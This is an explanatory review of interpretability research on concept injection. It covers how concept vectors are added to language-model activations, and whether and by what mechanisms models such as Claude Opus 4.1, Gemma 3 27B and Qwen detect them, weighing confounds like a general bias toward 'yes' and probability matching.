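# How language models might detect activations injected into them: the candidate mechanisms

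## Injected activations and the puzzle of noticing them

Concept injection is a technique for studying what a language model can report about its own internal state. Researchers take a vector that represents a concept, such as bread, and add it to the numbers the model computes while processing a text. They leave the text unchanged and ask the model whether it notices anything. Some models answer yes in a fair share of these trials, but almost never when the researchers have added nothing.

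Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, devised the test. Lindsey published it in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025 and then as a paper, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). The paper established that the effect exists in some Claude models but left open how it comes about.

### What a transformer does with a token

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Gemma 3 27B, the Google model that Macar and colleagues (2026) examined in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, has 62 layers.

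Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads carry information between positions: a head gives a weight to its own token position and to every earlier one, and brings over a mixture of the information there according to those weights. The MLP is a small network that works only on the vector at its own position. Heads and MLPs do not overwrite the vector they receive. They add their output to it, so the vector at each position is a running sum to which every layer contributes, and researchers call this sum the residual stream. With h for the residual stream at one position, a layer amounts to two additions:

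h → h + (outputs of the attention heads)

h → h + MLP(h)

After the last layer, a final matrix turns h into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, which determine the probabilities of the next token. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the last position of a prompt is the only one with access to all of it, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. When a model answers a yes-or-no question, the logits for "Yes" and "No" at that position determine the answer.

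A change to the residual stream at layer 37 can affect only later layers, both at the same position and, through attention, at later positions.

Researchers identify which components produce a behaviour by interfering with them. In activation patching, they replace a component's output in one run of the model with its output from another run. If the model's answer changes, the component contributes to it. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution, often by setting its output to its average or to its value in a run without injection.

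A transcoder is a separately trained network that imitates an MLP layer using many features, only a few of which are active at a time, so that people can inspect them one by one. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes a training method that penalises both the distance from the real MLP's output and the total activity of the features. The imitation is imperfect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found in 13 open-source transcoders that only features that match a single MLP neuron correspond stably to something in the MLP. The other features vary more between training runs. Researchers therefore need to check any circuit they find with transcoders against the model itself.

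### Making a concept vector and injecting it

A concept vector is a direction in the residual stream that represents a concept. To make one for bread, Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded the residual stream at a chosen layer, on the last token before the model's reply. He did the same for 100 baseline words, such as "desks" and "laughter", and subtracted the average of those recordings from the one for bread. This removes what the prompts share, such as the request to explain something, and leaves roughly the part specific to bread.

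The vectors represent their intended concepts only roughly. Lindsey concedes that they may carry other meanings for the model too. He also recorded the activations when the model was about to talk about the word in question, so a bread vector may include some readiness to talk about bread. This is one of the possible explanations of his result discussed later.

Injection means adding the vector v to the residual stream at a chosen layer and chosen token positions, multiplied by a factor α, the injection strength:

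h → h + αv

A real residual stream has thousands of dimensions, but four are enough for an example. Suppose the recording for bread is (3, 1, 0, 2) and the average for the baseline words is (1, 1, 1, 2). The concept vector is the difference, v = (2, 0, −1, 0). While the model processes an unrelated prompt, the residual stream at some position is h = (4, −2, 1, 3). With α = 2, the injection changes it to h + 2v = (8, −2, −1, 3).

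Every later layer then receives only the summed vector. Its first number is now 8, and nothing in that number shows that the model computed 4 of it and the experimenter added the other 4.

Papers scale α differently. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, rescale the concept vector to length 1, then multiply it by α times the length of h. In the example above, h has a length of about 5.5, so a strength of 0.5 on their scale would add about 1.2 times v. Lindsey's strength of 2 adds exactly twice v. Values of α can therefore be compared only within one paper.

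### Lindsey's experiment

In the prompt, a researcher who studies the model's internals explains that he can inject patterns, or "thoughts", into its "mind" and will do so on half of the trials. After a scripted "Ok." from the model, he begins the first trial by asking "Do you detect an injected thought?" and asks the model to say what the thought is about.

Injection begins at the blank line just before "Trial 1" and continues over every later token, including those in the model's reply. The explanation of the experiment comes before this point, so the model processes it with its activations intact. The injection also covers the position from which the model produces its first word, so the design does not show whether attention to earlier positions contributes to detection.

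A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, affirmed that there was an injected thought, and named the right concept or a close relative of it. The affirmation also had to come before the concept word or together with it, because a model under injection tends to mention the concept sooner or later, and once the word appears in the reply, the model could infer the injection from its own text. One trial with a late injection layer failed under this rule because the model first denied any injected thought, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", broke off, and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters.

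Lindsey tested 50 concept words at strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 and at layers throughout each model. Claude Opus 4.1 did best with a strength of 2 at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, succeeding on about 20% of trials. It produced no false positives in 100 control trials without injection.

Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of layer and strength and reports the best one, so the 20% figure represents about ten successes and is probably slightly too high. The 100 control trials produced no false positives, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. These uncertainties are too small to account for the difference between the two conditions. Lindsey also checked that the same vectors did not produce extra "yes" answers to unrelated questions.

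The model still failed to detect most injections. At low strengths it usually denied that anything was there. Sometimes the concept appeared in the denial itself. With a vector for "ocean" injected, the model wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high strengths the concept took over the reply, and the model given a vector for "vegetables" wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Detection succeeds at strengths between these extremes, and the range differs between concepts.

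Lindsey ran these tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outside researchers do not have access to the internals of the Claude models, so they cannot examine what happens between the injection and the answer. Later research on the internal mechanisms has used open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Macar and colleagues traced detection in Gemma 3 27B. Zou and colleagues studied attention heads in three smaller models from the Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma families. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters.

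*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reproduced Lindsey's pattern in Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, with very few false positives, but Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection. By the same measure, Llama-3.1-70B would have substantially stronger introspection than the Claude model Lindsey tested. The paper treats this as a reason to doubt the measure, and it is at least a reason to examine the mechanism before drawing strong conclusions from a detection rate.

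### Why detection is the puzzle

Lindsey's success rate combines detection (the model reports that something was injected, whether or not it can say what) and identification (the model correctly names the concept).

Identification is fairly easy to explain. Adding a bread vector to a late layer raises the logit for "bread", and researchers have long used such vectors to steer what models write about. In Lindsey's example, a model is asked what it is thinking about while an experimenter stimulates neurons that make the word "love" more likely. The model may begin with "I am thinking about" and then add "love" because the stimulation has made it the most likely next word. The report is correct, but the model did not need to register anything about its own state before the last word.

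It is less obvious how the model detects the injection. The vector comes from a prompt about bread, and the procedure for making it adds nothing about injections, experiments or oddity. The word "yes" isn't associated with bread either. To answer correctly, the model has to compute something about its residual stream, and Lindsey suggests that it computes whether the contents fit the rest of the context. A fixed threshold on "bread" would not work, because the same activations would be normal in a conversation about baking.

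It is also unclear why a model would contain such a computation. The models Lindsey tested were never injected with vectors during training, so whatever produces the reports must have developed for some other purpose.

Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, reach a similar view of detection from a different concern. They use "causal bypassing" to describe an intervention that causes a model to give an accurate report by a path that does not run through the state the report describes. A model's naming of the injected concept is very vulnerable to this problem, because the vector can promote the word directly. They thought a model's report that it had received an injection was much less vulnerable, because an "all caps" vector has nothing to do with the idea of receiving an injection. After a reader pointed out that the vector could make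 a "yes" more likely for other reasons, they added a note that this part of the experiment might also be affected.

What would a report have to satisfy to count as introspection? Lindsey sets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the model's description of its internal state is true.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on that state and would change if the state were different.
- Internality: the influence runs inside the model and does not pass through text the model has already written.
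- Metacognitive representation: the model internally registers the fact about its state (for instance, that there is a thought about love) before or while it reports it, instead of merely turning an impulse to say a word into the word.

The experiment addresses accuracy and grounding fairly directly, since the experimenter controls what goes into the model and when. The grading rule about word order addresses internality. Zou and colleagues apply a stricter version in which they score only the logits at the first output position, before the model has written anything, so they also don't need a second model as grader. Lindsey claims only indirect evidence for metacognitive representation. He argues that a "yes" to the detection question cannot be a direct translation of "bread" and so requires an intermediate step. This argument holds only if no simpler path leads from the vector to "yes",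 so the central issue is the mechanism of detection.

Later studies in open models measure detection and identification separately. Macar and colleagues distinguish the detection rate, the rate at which a model both detects the injection and identifies the concept, and a forced identification rate. For the forced rate, they begin the model's reply with a sentence affirming the injection, so the model only has to name the concept. In Gemma 3 27B, detection was most frequent when they injected in the middle layers, whereas forced identification kept improving towards the late layers. This pattern would be expected if naming the concept mostly involves reading out a vector close to the output, while detection requires further layers of processing after the injection.

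Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, sorted the replies that claimed detection by whether they named the right concept, a wrong one or none. The open models they tested could often detect an injection and then make up what it was about, so detection does not depend on knowing the concept. Zou and colleagues add a third task, localization, in which the model has to report which of ten token positions the experimenters altered.

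There are several possible explanations of detection. The injected vector may simply push the model towards "yes", whatever the question. Or it may make the model more likely to mention the concept, and "yes" is the answer that leads to mentioning it. The anomaly-detection explanation is that some computation responds when activations differ from what is normal in the context, and this response changes the model's usual "no" to a "yes". Alternatively, attention heads at the position of the answer might pick up altered states at other token positions and use them to determine the report. Finally, there may be no general detector, only several narrow circuits that each support one kind of report and partly reuse mechanisms that serve other purposes. Lindsey considers this the most prosaic reading of his results.

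## Explanations that need no detector

Lindsey infers from a correct "yes" that the model registered the injection internally. This inference fails if the injected vector can produce a "yes" through a simpler mechanism. Researchers have proposed several such mechanisms and checked them with control questions, recombined vectors and rewritten prompts. None of these mechanisms involves the model computing whether its activations are abnormal.

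### A push toward "yes"

An injection disturbs the model's computation, and a disturbed model might simply become readier to say "yes" to anything. The quantity to watch is the gap between the two answers at the position where the model replies:

Δ = logit("Yes") − logit("No")

If we consider only the tokens "Yes" and "No", the probability of "Yes" is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". A model that denies injections in control trials has a Δ well below zero, and anything that raises Δ far enough will look like detection.

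Victor Godet (2025), in *Introspection or confusion?*, tested this objection in Mistral-Small, an open-weight model with 22 billion parameters. Godet took the difference between the model's activations for a greeting in ordinary letters and for the same greeting in capitals, added it to the residual stream at the last token, and asked "Do you detect an injected thought?" As a control, Godet repeated the injection but asked "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" Without an injection, the model answered "no" to both questions. As the injection strength rose, Δ rose in much the same way on both, and varying the injection layer also produced the same profile for both. Random vectors had a similar effect, as did injections into Qwen and Llama models as small as 0.5 to 1 billion parameters.

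At an injection strength of about 6, Mistral answered "yes" to the question about injected thoughts and still answered "no" to the arithmetic question. A uniform push toward "yes" can produce this pattern without any detection if the two questions start with different log-odds of "Yes" (Δ). Suppose Δ is −5 for the detection question and −12 for the arithmetic question, and the injection adds 7 to both. The probability of "Yes" then rises from 0.7% to 88% on the detection question but only reaches 0.7% on the arithmetic question. Lindsey's control with unrelated questions counts answers and would miss a shift that small, so it cannot rule out this kind of push.

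*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared the shifts directly in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers told the model that they might inject a thought at a marked sentence, injected one of ten concept vectors there, and asked for a YES or NO. Without injection, Δ was −3.96. They counted a trial as a detection if Δ rose above this baseline, and by that count the model was right in 97.3% of trials when they injected at layer 0 with a strength of 5. They then repeated the injections with factual questions to which the answer is "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. At the same setting, Δ rose by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on the factual ones. Over all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999. A general shift toward "yes" is therefore enough to explain the detections in this experiment. Even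 with the injection, Δ on the detection question averaged −0.77, so the model still favored "no" on average.

A push toward "yes" can produce such curves. Godet suspected that a disturbance can also produce them by making the model less sure of whatever it was going to answer, so that Δ drifts toward zero from either side. Agastya Sridharan (2026), in *Introspection or entropy*, tested the two explanations by reversing the questions. "Is the Earth flat?" became "Is the Earth round?", and the detection question became whether this was a control trial. A push toward "yes" should make the model more certain that the Earth is round, whereas a drift toward zero should make it less certain. Sridharan ran this test on 14 open-weight models from five families. The averages per model were mixed, but the results for individual questions showed more clearly that large gaps between the two answers shrank,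 whichever answer they favoured.

However, an injection that only shrinks Δ toward zero never changes its sign, so the model says "yes" at most half of the time. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports a 97% detection rate for the concept "trees" in Gemma 3 27B, so something specific to that vector must push Δ past zero.

Sridharan also subtracted the shift on factual questions from the shift on the detection question. Across the 14 models, the average difference was 0.013 logits, indistinguishable from zero. But individual models varied widely: +4.14 for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, +3.27 for a Llama with 3 billion, −2.79 for an OLMo with 7 billion and −2.83 for a Qwen with 32 billion. A push that doesn't depend on the question should give a difference of roughly zero in every model, not just on average. The subtraction is hard to interpret in any case. If Δ drifts toward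 zero, a question with a lower baseline shifts more, so the difference between the two shifts partly measures the difference between the two baselines.

The best evidence against a general push toward "yes" comes from larger models. In *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, an earlier version of their paper on content-agnostic detection, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) asked Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B 20 unrelated questions while injecting the ten vectors each model detected most often, with 750 trials per question. Qwen answered "no" to 18 of the questions without injection. With injection, it answered "yes" in under 3% of trials for 17 of those 18. The exception was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", at 22.7%. Llama also had one exception, a question about whether snakes have eyelids.

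Besides these answer rates, Lederman and Mahowald examined which answer the model favoured at earlier layers. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer to estimate the favoured answer there. On the unrelated questions, injection mostly lowered the ratio of "yes" to "no". On the detection question, it often raised the ratio in the middle layers to between 10 and 1,000 times its control value, even in trials where the model went on to deny the injection. Because the model starts from a firm "no" on both kinds of question, neither a push toward "yes" nor a drift toward even odds would move the two ratios in opposite directions.

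Results are less clear for models of intermediate size. A reader of *Introspection or confusion?* reran the test on Gemma 2 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters, using vectors made with Lindsey's method. With the vector for "logic" in the larger model, Δ shifted to "yes" on the detection question while the control stayed below its baseline, but with the vector for "confusion", the two rose together.

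A narrower bias survives in large models. Lederman and Mahowald still told the model that half of the trials would be controls, but asked it an absurd question: "Is Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow's mind?" Without injection, the model always said "no". With injection, it said "yes" far more often than it did to ordinary factual questions. They also asked whether the model was seeing images, had hands it could feel, could touch things or could see the user's face. They concluded that injection makes a model somewhat more willing to affirm strange claims about itself, though less so the more implausible the claim. Similarly, when Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment, injection raised affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested any awareness of the injected concept.

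Questions about snakes and diamonds are therefore too easy to serve as a fair control. A fair control question must sound as odd as the detection question and use the same framing.

### Asking where instead of whether

Another way to avoid the problem is to ask a question that can't be answered "yes". Hahami and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B ten numbered sentences, injected a vector at the tokens of one of them, and had the model complete a statement giving the number of the sentence with the injected thought. They targeted each sentence in turn without changing the text, so neither the wording nor a bias toward certain numbers could produce a high score. Random guessing would score 10%. The model's accuracy was 88% with injection at layer 2 and 65% to 76% at the next two layers, and it fell to chance beyond layer 8.

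They also injected the same vector into two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger. They swapped the strengths after each trial to cancel any preference for "1" or "2". With strengths of 3 and 7 at layer 3, the model chose correctly 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was lower when the strengths were closer. The model could therefore compare the strengths of two injections, even though its yes-or-no answers carried no information about the injection. A follow-up paper, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026), recommends localization as a test that avoids the "yes" confound in small models.

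In *Introspection via localization* (2025), Godet used a similar test that does not depend on yes-or-no answers. The model chooses among five sentences, so chance is 20%. Models with about a billion parameters scored above chance, and accuracy improved with size. In a small sweep over the layers of Gemma 3 27B, accuracy reached 98% when Godet injected at layer 18 of 62. Godet had been sceptical but wrote that the result had changed his mind. He suggested that a tendency not to report injections may limit small models more than an inability to register them.

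Godet tested whether these models name the altered sentence whatever the question. When asked which sentence they preferred, they chose it no more often than chance. But readers who ran further controls in the discussion of *Introspection via localization* found that Qwen2.5-14B picked out the altered sentence just as often when asked which sentence was the most abstract. When they left the activations alone and put typing errors into one sentence, both Qwen and Gemma 3 27B always named that sentence as the one with the injected thought. When one sentence contained errors and another carried a real injection, Qwen chose the one with errors in about 94% of trials, even after a warning that one of the sentences might be a decoy.

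Localization therefore answers the "yes" objection, because the model's response depends on where the injection was. But that may be only because the altered sentence reads as odd. The model is also told that an injection took place, so success doesn't show whether it would have reported one unprompted. Studies of attention heads address the separate question of how information about the altered position reaches the answer.

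### A route to mentioning the concept

In Lindsey's prompt, the only natural way for a model with a bread vector to bring up bread is to claim an injected thought and then say what it is about. It might begin with "yes" because that answer lets it go on to mention bread.

Lindsey tested this by changing the last line of the prompt to tell the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model could then talk about an injected concept such as bread just as easily after a denial. Claude Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials, close to the original 20%. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues used the same variant on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B and added one that rewards detection but penalises any mention of a concept. The models still detected injections at moderate rates, with no false positives.

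The result with the penalty is the more informative of the two, because a tendency to plan toward the concept should have made the model less likely to claim detection there, or at least no more likely. This account explains little beyond replies such as the one about "typical amphitheaters", in which the concept appears before the claim.

### One "yes" direction

The general push is the same for every vector. In a more selective version of this explanation, some concept vectors happen to lie partly along a direction in the residual stream that makes the model agree, and those are the concepts it "detects". This would account for the large differences between concepts and for Gemma's 97% on trees.

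Macar and colleagues had the material to test it, with 500 concepts injected into Gemma 3 27B at layer 37 and a strength of 4. They divided the concepts at a detection rate of 32%, which gave 242 detected and 258 undetected ones. Subtracting the average vector of the undetected group from that of the detected group yields the direction that best expresses the difference between them, here called d and scaled to length 1. Every concept vector v then splits into two parts:

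v = (v · d) d + residual

The projection, v · d, measures how far the vector v extends along d. The residual is the part of v perpendicular to d. If d alone decided the answer, replacing a detected concept's projection with that of an undetected concept should make it go undetected, and replacing its residual should make no difference.

They made both exchanges, each time borrowing the part from a random concept in the opposite group.

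| | Detected concepts | Undetected concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Original vector | 66.1% | 8.8% |
| Projection swapped | 39.0% | 34.2% |
| Residual swapped | 44.4% | 32.8% |

The two groups are 57 percentage points apart. Each exchange closes between 38% and 47% of that gap, in both directions, so direction d carries a real part of the effect, but the residual matters almost as much as the projection. Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated the exchanges with a direction fitted by regression to separate the two groups. This makes it less likely that the residual matters only because d is a poor estimate of the true "yes" direction.

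Their other test does not depend on finding the right direction at all. Take two concepts, A and B, and inject the difference A − B. Then inject B − A, which points exactly the opposite way. Suppose the model reports an injection whenever a score along some fixed direction w exceeds a threshold. With α for the injection strength and b for the score without injection, it says "yes" when

b + α(w · v) > 0.

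Since the model outputs "no" in control trials, b must be negative. For both v and −v to produce a "yes", b + α(w · v) and b − α(w · v) would both have to be positive. Their sum, 2b, would then be positive too, which contradicts b being negative. So for any w, at most one of the two opposite injections can trigger a report.

Macar and colleagues tested 1,000 pairs of detected concepts and 1,000 pairs of undetected ones. Opposite directions both triggered detection in 23.3% of the detected pairs and 3.2% of the undetected pairs. If detection depended on a single linear direction, this would not happen in any pair. Lindsey found something similar in Claude Opus 4.1, where the negative of a concept vector, at a strength of 4, triggered detection about as often as the vector itself.

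Detecting both v and −v requires a response that is not linear in the injected vector, and the circuit of evidence carriers and gate features in Gemma is one candidate for producing it. But a nonlinear response does not have to come from a detector, since a model that any large disturbance disrupts would also respond to v and −v alike. The gap between 23.3% and 3.2% counts against this explanation, because both groups received disturbances of the same general kind. Macar and colleagues also found, in a separate analysis, that the length of the vectors could not explain which ones the model detects. Lindsey's random vectors were also less effective than concept vectors. The model reported none of them until they were as long as a concept vector at a strength of 8, and at that length it reported only 9 out of 100.

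The content of d does not suggest agreement either. Through the logit lens, it favours tokens such as "facts" and "knowledge" and disfavours "confused" and "ambiguous". Macar and colleagues also removed d from the vectors of detected concepts and extracted the three main directions from what was left. Each of these triggered detection by itself when injected with either a positive or a negative sign.

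### Text that looks unlikely to an altered model

Lederman and Mahowald consider a subtler possibility called probability matching. A bread vector in the residual stream makes the model assign a higher probability to text about bread. Neither the conversation so far nor the model's scripted reply, "Ok.", is about bread, so the text looks odd given those predictions. Because the prompt has just supplied a reason why things might be odd, the model infers that someone has injected a thought. They compare this to correctly concluding that you are drunk because the room is spinning, which you infer from how the world looks rather than from any direct sign of your altered state.

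On this account, the model judges the text, so it shouldn't matter whose conversation the text records. Lederman and Mahowald therefore added a third-person version of the experiment. The model reads a transcript in which a researcher asks a fictional model Lindsey's question, and it has to judge whether the fictional model received an injection. The transcript stops before the answer, so the only evidence is an "Ok." Lederman and Mahowald inject the vector into the model reading the transcript. If that model relies on the oddness of the text, it should report an injection as often for the fictional model as for itself.

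With 821 concepts, neither version produced false positives in Qwen3-235B or Llama 3.1 405B. Injection raised third-person reports clearly above zero, although the models had no grounds for them, but first-person reports were usually more frequent. In Qwen, the difference reached 51 percentage points when the injection was a quarter of the way through the network at the highest strength, and 46 points when it was slightly deeper and at a lower strength. In Llama, the difference peaked at 15 points. When the injection was at 65% to 75% of Qwen's depth, third-person reports rose steeply and, at the highest strengths, became more frequent than first-person ones.

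Probability matching, or some other effect that doesn't depend on whose state the question is about, can therefore explain most late-layer detection in Qwen and a good part of detection in Llama, but it leaves a large share of early-layer detection in Qwen unexplained. The comparison is imperfect because the third-person version is one long prompt and the first-person version is a short exchange. Δ may therefore start lower in one than in the other, and the same shift would then produce different rates of "yes". Godet's objection to counting answers also applies here.

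A further experiment partly answers this objection. Lederman and Mahowald replaced the scripted "Ok." with the concept word itself, so that the model, or the fictional model in the transcript, appears to say "Blood." for no reason. They wanted to test whether models detect the same oddness in both cases but are less likely to attribute strange states to others. If oddness were enough to prompt a claim of injection, and models made that claim more readily about themselves, an unaltered model should claim an injection after finding "Blood." in its own reply. Unaltered models never did, but they did claim that the fictional model had an injection, in 58% of cases for Qwen and 29% for Llama.

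Injection then moved Qwen's two answers in opposite directions. Reports about itself became more frequent than with "Ok.", while reports about the other model fell from 58% to as low as 34%. Probability matching predicts the fall, since a model injected with the vector for blood assigns "Blood." a higher probability, but it cannot predict the rise. A push toward "yes" cannot explain the fall, and a drift toward uncertainty should have stopped near 50%.

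When the models named a wrong concept, they most often named "apple". Of 4,733 replies in which Qwen claimed detection and named a specific wrong concept, 3,542, or 75%, named "apple". For Llama, the share was 21%. The word makes up only 0.003% of the words in a large corpus of film subtitles. Qwen seems to treat it as a default noun, since it assigns "apple" a probability of 97% when asked simply to name a word. Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen's other wrong guesses also tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

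Whatever triggers the model's report of an injected concept carries little information about what the concept is. If the model read the concept before reporting it, its errors should at least resemble the target, with "cake" for "bread" more common than "apple" for "algorithms", but they don't follow this pattern. Correct answers also came later than wrong ones. "Apple" typically appeared about 12 words into a reply, while the correct word appeared after about 15 words when the concept was injected at 20% of the network's depth and about 43 words at 35%.

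This bears on another of Sridharan's tests in *Introspection or entropy*, which asked each model whether it detected a thought about a named concept while a vector for either that concept or a very different one was injected. The matching concept did not produce a significantly larger shift toward "yes" in any of the 14 models. Sridharan takes this as evidence against introspection. It is good evidence that the models did not detect which concept was injected, but a detector that registers only that something is wrong would fail the test in the same way.

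### Causal bypassing

These accounts also bear on causal bypassing, Morris and Plunkett's term for an intervention that causes an accurate report without acting through the reported state. Lindsey's design shows that the injection caused the answer, but not whether it did so through that state.

A model could name an injected concept without detecting the injection, because the vector directly promotes the concept word. Hahami and colleagues left naming out of their measurements for this reason. A report of detection is harder to explain this way, since a bread vector would directly promote "I detect an injected thought" only by accident.

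The push toward "yes" and the "yes" direction are such accidents, which is why the tests above matter to Morris and Plunkett's argument. Probability matching is harder to classify. The altered state influences the report by changing what the model expects to read, but the model's conclusion is about the text. Whether this counts as a bypass depends on whether the state to be reported is "my expectations have changed" or "someone altered my activations", and the experiments do not settle that.

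One safeguard is to stop the injection before the model answers. A co-author of *Latent Introspection* objected to Sridharan that the injection in those experiments continued while the model was writing its reply, so the vector was still raising the probability of the words under study. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues inject only during an earlier part of the conversation and stop before they question the model, so any effect on the answer has to pass through what attention retrieves from the earlier positions. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt in Qwen3-235B, detection rates hardly changed, but correct mentions of the concept dropped sharply, especially with injections in the middle and later layers.

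We would expect that pattern if the continuing vector supplies the word and something earlier supplies the "yes". A bypass remains possible, because an injection during the prompt can still shift the first word of the answer.

### What the simpler accounts still explain

In the tests that Hahami and colleagues and Godet ran on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-Small, a shift common to all yes-or-no questions explains all of the apparent detection. In much larger models, the same explanation accounts only for a greater tendency to affirm strange claims within the experiment's framing. This seriously qualifies the results of any study whose controls are plain factual questions.

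In Gemma 3 27B, a single direction, d, still partly predicts how often the model detects a concept. Macar and colleagues found that the projection onto d accounts for about 31% of the variation in detection rates between concepts, while a regression on the full concept vectors accounts for 44%. The activity of transcoder features in later layers accounts for 62%, so detection depends a good deal on what the model computes from the vector after the injection.

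Probability matching is most plausible when the injection is late and strong, and it may also help explain how models name the concept. In both models that Lederman and Mahowald tested, correct identification peaked at the layers where third-person reports were most frequent, which suggests that the models work out the concept afterwards from the distorted expectations. Still, the simplest explanation for most correct names is that the injection directly makes the concept word more likely.

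Two fairly specific results are hard to explain with any of these accounts. Qwen3-235B reports injections in its early layers far more often for itself than for another, and some concepts in Gemma 3 27B trigger a report from opposite directions. No one has yet run both tests on the same model while also measuring logits on equally strange control questions.

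## Comparing activations with what is expected

Lindsey suggests anomaly detection as the mechanism, a computation that responds when activations differ from what is normal in the context. This would explain results that the simpler explanations do not, such as reports triggered by two exactly opposite injections. But the several possible meanings of "different from normal" lead to different predictions, and some are much harder for a transformer to compute than others.

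### One neuron for each direction

Lindsey notes that a single MLP layer could detect departures from one fixed baseline if it had a neuron for each direction in which departures matter. He gives no formula, but the proposal translates easily into the standard form of a neuron:

a = ReLU(w · (h − μ) − b)

Here h is the residual stream at one position, μ is its normal value, w is a direction of length 1 and b is a tolerance. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The product w · (h − μ) measures how far h has moved from normal along w, so the neuron is active only when that distance exceeds b. Because w · μ is a constant, the neuron can include it in its threshold instead of storing μ and subtracting it.

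In a simple example, the residual stream has two dimensions, the normal value is μ = (4, 1) and the tolerance is 2. Four neurons, with w = (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), cover both signs of both axes. Later layers add up the four outputs, and Δ, the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", equals this sum minus 2. In a control trial, h is (5, 0). The experimenter then injects v = (0, 3) at a strength of 2, and afterwards −v at the same strength.

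| | h | h − μ | Sum of outputs | Δ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | (5, 0) | (1, −1) | 0 | −2 | No |
| 2v added | (5, 6) | (1, 5) | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| 2v subtracted | (5, −6) | (1, −7) | 5 | 3 | Yes |

Small deviations stay within the tolerance and have no effect. A different neuron handles each sign, so positive and negative injections both lead to a "Yes", which no single linear direction can achieve.

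The residual stream of Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 dimensions, so covering both signs of every axis would take 10,752 neurons. Each MLP layer has 21,504 neurons, according to Google's configuration file for the model, so one layer could do this with half its neurons. This count is approximate because the layers use a gated function instead of ReLU.

Using neurons that each check a single axis would also work badly, because real concept vectors do not lie along single axes. A vector spread evenly over 5,376 axes has only about 1/73 of its length on each. Macar and colleagues give an average length of 4,664 for their concept vectors, so at their usual strength of 4, an evenly spread injection would change each axis by about 250. Each neuron would have to distinguish that change from ordinary variation.

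A detector could use fewer neurons by covering only the directions along which concepts differ. There seem to be far fewer of these. In the same data, the cosine similarity between pairs of concept vectors has a standard deviation of 0.281. Random directions would give 0.014 in 5,376 dimensions, and would give 0.281 only in a space of about 13 dimensions. The figure of 13 is a rough estimate dominated by a few strong directions, but it suggests that a modest number of neurons could cover much of the space that concept vectors occupy. Such a detector would miss most injections outside that space.

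### An expectation that depends on the prompt

A worse problem with a fixed μ is that the detector can mistake the topic of a conversation for an injection. Suppose the second axis in the example represents bread and the conversation is about baking. The residual stream might then be (5, 6) with nothing injected. The injection produced the same vector in the neutral conversation, so the detector reports an injection here too. Raising the tolerance to 5 would prevent this false positive, but the detector would then miss the real injection. When two situations produce the same h, no choice of w, μ and b can separate them. Lindsey concedes that what counts as normal depends on the prompt, so the actual mechanism must be more sophisticated than a neuron per direction.

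A transformer does have the means to compute an expectation that changes with the prompt. The construction below is a sketch of what the architecture permits, not a circuit found in any model. It relies on the fact that the residual stream has room for both the present content and a record of what the conversation makes likely. Let a third number in h hold the expected amount of bread. After the injection into the neutral conversation, h is (5, 6, 1), with much more bread than expected. In the baking conversation, it is (5, 6, 7). A neuron with weights (0, 1, −1) and a tolerance of 2 computes 6 − 1 − 2 = 3 in the neutral conversation and is active. In the baking conversation it computes 6 − 7 − 2 = −3, which ReLU turns into 0. In general:

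a = ReLU(w · h − u · h − b)

The direction w reads the content and u reads the expectation. A single ordinary neuron can compare the two, since w − u is also a direction. The comparison is easy, but getting a usable expectation into the residual stream is harder.

Attention heads could supply an expectation from earlier positions, since what the conversation has been about is a fair guide to what belongs in it now. In Lindsey's design, the explanation before "Trial 1" keeps its normal activations, so a head that reads from there would retrieve an expectation unaffected by the injection. Layers below the injection layer could also write an expectation at the answer position, which the injection adds to but does not erase.

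The comparison could take place inside an attention head. A head attends more strongly to an earlier position when the query vector from the current position agrees more closely with the key vector from the earlier one, as measured by their dot product. Lindsey suggests such a mechanism for a related task, in which a model judges whether it meant to say a word that an experimenter had put into its reply. The query would represent the word, and the key would represent what the model had been about to say.

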